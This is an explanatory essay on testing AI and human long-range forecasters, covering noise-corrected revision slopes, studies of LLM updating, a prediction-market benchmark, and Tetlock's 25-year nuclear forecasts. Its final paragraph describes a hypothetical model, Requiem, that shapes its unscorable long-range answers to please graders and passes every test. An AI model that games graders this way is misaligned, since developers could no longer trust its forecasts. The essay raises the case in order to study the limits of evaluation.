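If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and the true forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the slope is −0.083. That is more than twice as far from zero as the average He and colleagues measured for forecasting. They didn't correct for noise, but independent noise lowers scores, so it can't explain their positive scores.

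*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects the slope with an earlier reading. Let b(t) be the reading at time t and Δ(t) the revision from b(t) to b(t+1). The corrected slope is

Cov[Δ(t), b(t−1)] / Cov[b(t), b(t−1)].

This works because the noise in b(t−1) is unrelated to the noise in the later readings. The developer needs three readings, which span two years if taken yearly. In the study's simulation of a rational agent, the slope was −0.035 before correction and 0.002 after it, and the corrected slope is indistinguishable from zero.

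The corrections for noise can also remove real overreaction. If a forecast jumps too far on one year's news and falls back the next year, the two revisions have opposite signs, as they would with noise, so the correction for excess movement subtracts some of the overreaction. The corrected slope also fails to detect this overreaction, because the earlier reading came before the news. Running the forecaster several times on the same day avoids the problem by measuring the noise directly.

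The study found that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreacted to new data even after correction. The models chose experiments in batches, deciding for example which chemicals to combine, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model used their reasoning to estimate how likely they thought it was that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. Both statistics indicated overreaction at every stage, and the first revision was about three times as large as later ones.

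The chemistry models overreacted, whereas the models that He and colleagues tested became entrenched in their views. This could be because the models were different, but it is probably because only the chemistry models received new data. A forecaster could have both faults, becoming more confident as it thinks and then giving up too much of its earlier view when it receives new evidence. A developer should measure revisions with and without new evidence separately, because the two faults may cancel out in a combined measurement.

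### Does the forecast move correctly when news arrives?

Until outcomes arrive, a forecaster that never changes its answer passes all the tests described so far. To detect it, the developer has to know what news came in and how a good forecaster would have responded.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, judged changes in language models' forecasts against changes in the Metaculus community forecast. They collected 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item that appeared while the question was open. Each model gave a probability before and after reading the news item.

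The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the community's 35% of the time. Guessing at random among the three options (up, down and no change) would have matched 33% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues directly asked which way the forecast should move, the best model matched the community 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, generally made the larger ones worse.

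The answer format may explain part of the poor result. Models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, but even a slight change in the community forecast counted as a move. A model that correctly judged the news to be slightly encouraging had to either leave its forecast unchanged or change it by far too much. The community's revisions can also be wrong or reflect other news. The largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

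*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested stronger models on 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions stayed open for 2 to 337 days. Ten models forecast each question at five points between its opening and close, both with and without web search. The models couldn't see the market price.

The next table compares the three best models overall, using web search, with the market. A score of 0.1 means the model's Brier penalty was 10% lower than the market's, and −0.1 means it was 10% higher.

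| Model | Just after opening | Halfway | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.167 | −0.136 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 0.118 | −0.311 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.085 | −0.344 | −0.960 |

Four of the ten models beat the market at the start, but all ten were far behind by the end. The models' forecasts may still have improved, because these scores are relative to the market's forecasts, which were improving too. But the market's forecasts clearly improved much more with the information that arrived while the questions were open.

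Web search improved every model's overall score but worsened the score in six of the 50 combinations of model and date. On political questions, GPT-5.2 was almost level with the market without search, but with search its penalty was 48% higher than the market's. The study gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Beating the market price soon after a market opens is only mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting. Little relevant news has appeared at that point, which is also true for decades of a 30-year question. But few people may have traded yet, so the early price could be easy to beat.

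A developer can also test a forecaster against its own earlier predictions. Suppose it gives an event a 10% chance. It also gives a 20% chance that a coming scientific assessment will be alarming, and predicts that an alarming assessment would raise its forecast to 30% and a reassuring one would lower it to 5%. The assessment turns out to be alarming, but the forecast rises only to 15%. If the forecaster had predicted that smaller rise, its original forecast should have been 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. The developer learns that something was wrong without waiting for the outcome, but not whether 15% or 30% is the better response.

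### Scoring questions of increasing length

The developer can also test the model on events after its training data end whose outcomes are already known, using deadlines one month, six months and a year or more after that date. If accuracy falls quickly over this range, there is little reason to trust the model's 30-year forecasts.

Raw Brier scores would exaggerate the decline. With a constant yearly risk, an event that has a 10% chance of happening within 30 years has only a 1.7% chance of happening within five. A perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.017 on the five-year question and 0.09 on the 30-year one. A better measure is

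1 − (forecaster's penalty / penalty for always forecasting the base rate),

where the base rate is the fraction of similar events that happen within the same period. This gives zero for a forecaster who knows only the base rate and 1 for perfect foresight.

The questions should also cover the same subjects at every length. If the one-month questions are about share prices and the two-year questions are about treaties, the comparison mixes the effect of time with the effect of subject. Rare events require large samples. Five-year risks of 1.7% and 3.7% correspond to 30-year risks of 10% and 20%, and telling the two five-year risks apart by two standard errors takes about 190 independent questions.

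The main limitation is that recent models can be tested only on short-range forecasts. In December 2026, a model whose training data end in January 2025 has less than two years of unseen outcomes to forecast. Testing longer forecasts requires an older, weaker model or evidence from people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also shows how accurate participants were on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved.

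Experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

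Losing to such rules doesn't mean the participants had no skill. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose someone waits three years and then scores 38 independent questions like the running example. Each event has about a 1% chance of having happened, so there is a 67% chance that none has. In that case, always answering 0% beats a perfect forecaster.

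The simple rules would have done badly on the questions about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Someone who trusted the superforecasters because of their earlier records would have been more surprised than someone who trusted the experts.

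Participants' short-range accuracy had a near-zero correlation with their forecasts of long-term risk. Nobody yet knows which of those forecasts were right, so the correlation doesn't show that short-range accuracy is useless for judging long-range accuracy.

For example, suppose the true risk is 5%. Four people with good short-range records say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while four with poor records say 1%, 1%, 9% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-range accuracy has no correlation with the forecasts. Yet the first group's individual forecasts are much closer to the true risk, with an average squared error of 0.5 squared percentage points, compared with 16 for the second group. A strong correlation wouldn't have settled the question either, since the people with good short-range records could share a mistaken view of the distant future.

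A developer can't use these short-range scores to choose between people who think the long-term risk is high and those who think it is low, because both groups contain accurate forecasters. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, which will extend the test to eight years.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Longer records are rare. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

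On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier penalty of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists were ahead after five years and still ahead after 25. This is direct evidence that a group's short-range accuracy can carry over to long-range questions, at least on one subject. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with time.

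The specialists' penalty on nuclear weapons rose from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but this doesn't mean that their skill declined. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.023 at five years, when only one of the 42 questions had resolved "yes", and 0.105 at 25 years, when five had. The specialists were therefore only slightly better than the base rate at five years, but had about half its penalty at 25. For borders, their penalty at 25 years was about 0.15, compared with 0.174 for the base rate.

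These numbers come from very few events. The five "yes" answers on nuclear weapons involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan's 1998 tests counted at all three distances for the 1997 group. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 points, so they couldn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk in their answers. With that scale and about a minute per country, they answered zero 65% of the time.

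Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the errors and extended them to 50 and 100 years. On this projection, the nuclear specialists would still do better at 100 years than someone who always answers 50%, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage at just over 50 years. But always answering 50% is easy to beat when most events don't happen. Answering 0% to every 25-year question about nuclear weapons would have given an error of 0.12, less than half the 0.25 for answering 50%. Each curve is also fitted to only three forecast lengths, which share many of the same events.

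People's forecasts for different periods also need to be consistent. A constant risk of 10% per five years implies a 41% risk over 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year risk of at least 10% made longer-range forecasts that were lower than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk calculation. A developer can run the same check on an AI forecaster in minutes, although a gap could reflect a predicted change in the risk rather than an inconsistency.

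In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table gives the average forecasts.

| Within | Nuclear weapons specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better at 10 and 25 years because no nuclear attack occurred. Knowing which group scored better doesn't change the 50-year estimate much, because the two groups almost agree on it. The specialists' better scores could also have been luck, since one run of history isn't enough to tell whether the yearly risk was 5% or almost zero. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists' average penalty would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others.

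### What a forecaster could pass and still get wrong

Even if a forecaster passes all of these checks and its five-year forecasts are exactly right, most of its 30-year forecast remains untested. With a constant yearly risk, the first five years account for only 1.7 of the 10 percentage points in the 30-year forecast. The other 8.3 depend on the forecaster's assumptions about the following 25 years, which none of its scores test.

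The nuclear specialists' average forecasts imply an 11% chance of an attack in the first 25 years and, if none occurs, about a 20% chance in the next 25. Even if we knew the true chance for the first period, we couldn't tell whether they were right to expect the danger to nearly double.

Tests of revisions can also fail to detect a wrong starting probability. Detecting that a 10% forecast should be 20% requires about 1,080 independent question-years, so a developer with the minimum of 1,000 question-years would miss the error about half the time, and more often if the revisions are correlated.

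Passing the tests of revisions also wouldn't show that the model is trying to be accurate on questions nobody can score yet. In Arun's example, the model Requiem wrote its long-range answers to please graders. If graders kept liking the same 30-year forecast, Requiem would keep giving it. The forecast would hardly change, so the tests would not detect the problem, and Requiem would still look like an excellent forecaster on every question short enough to score.
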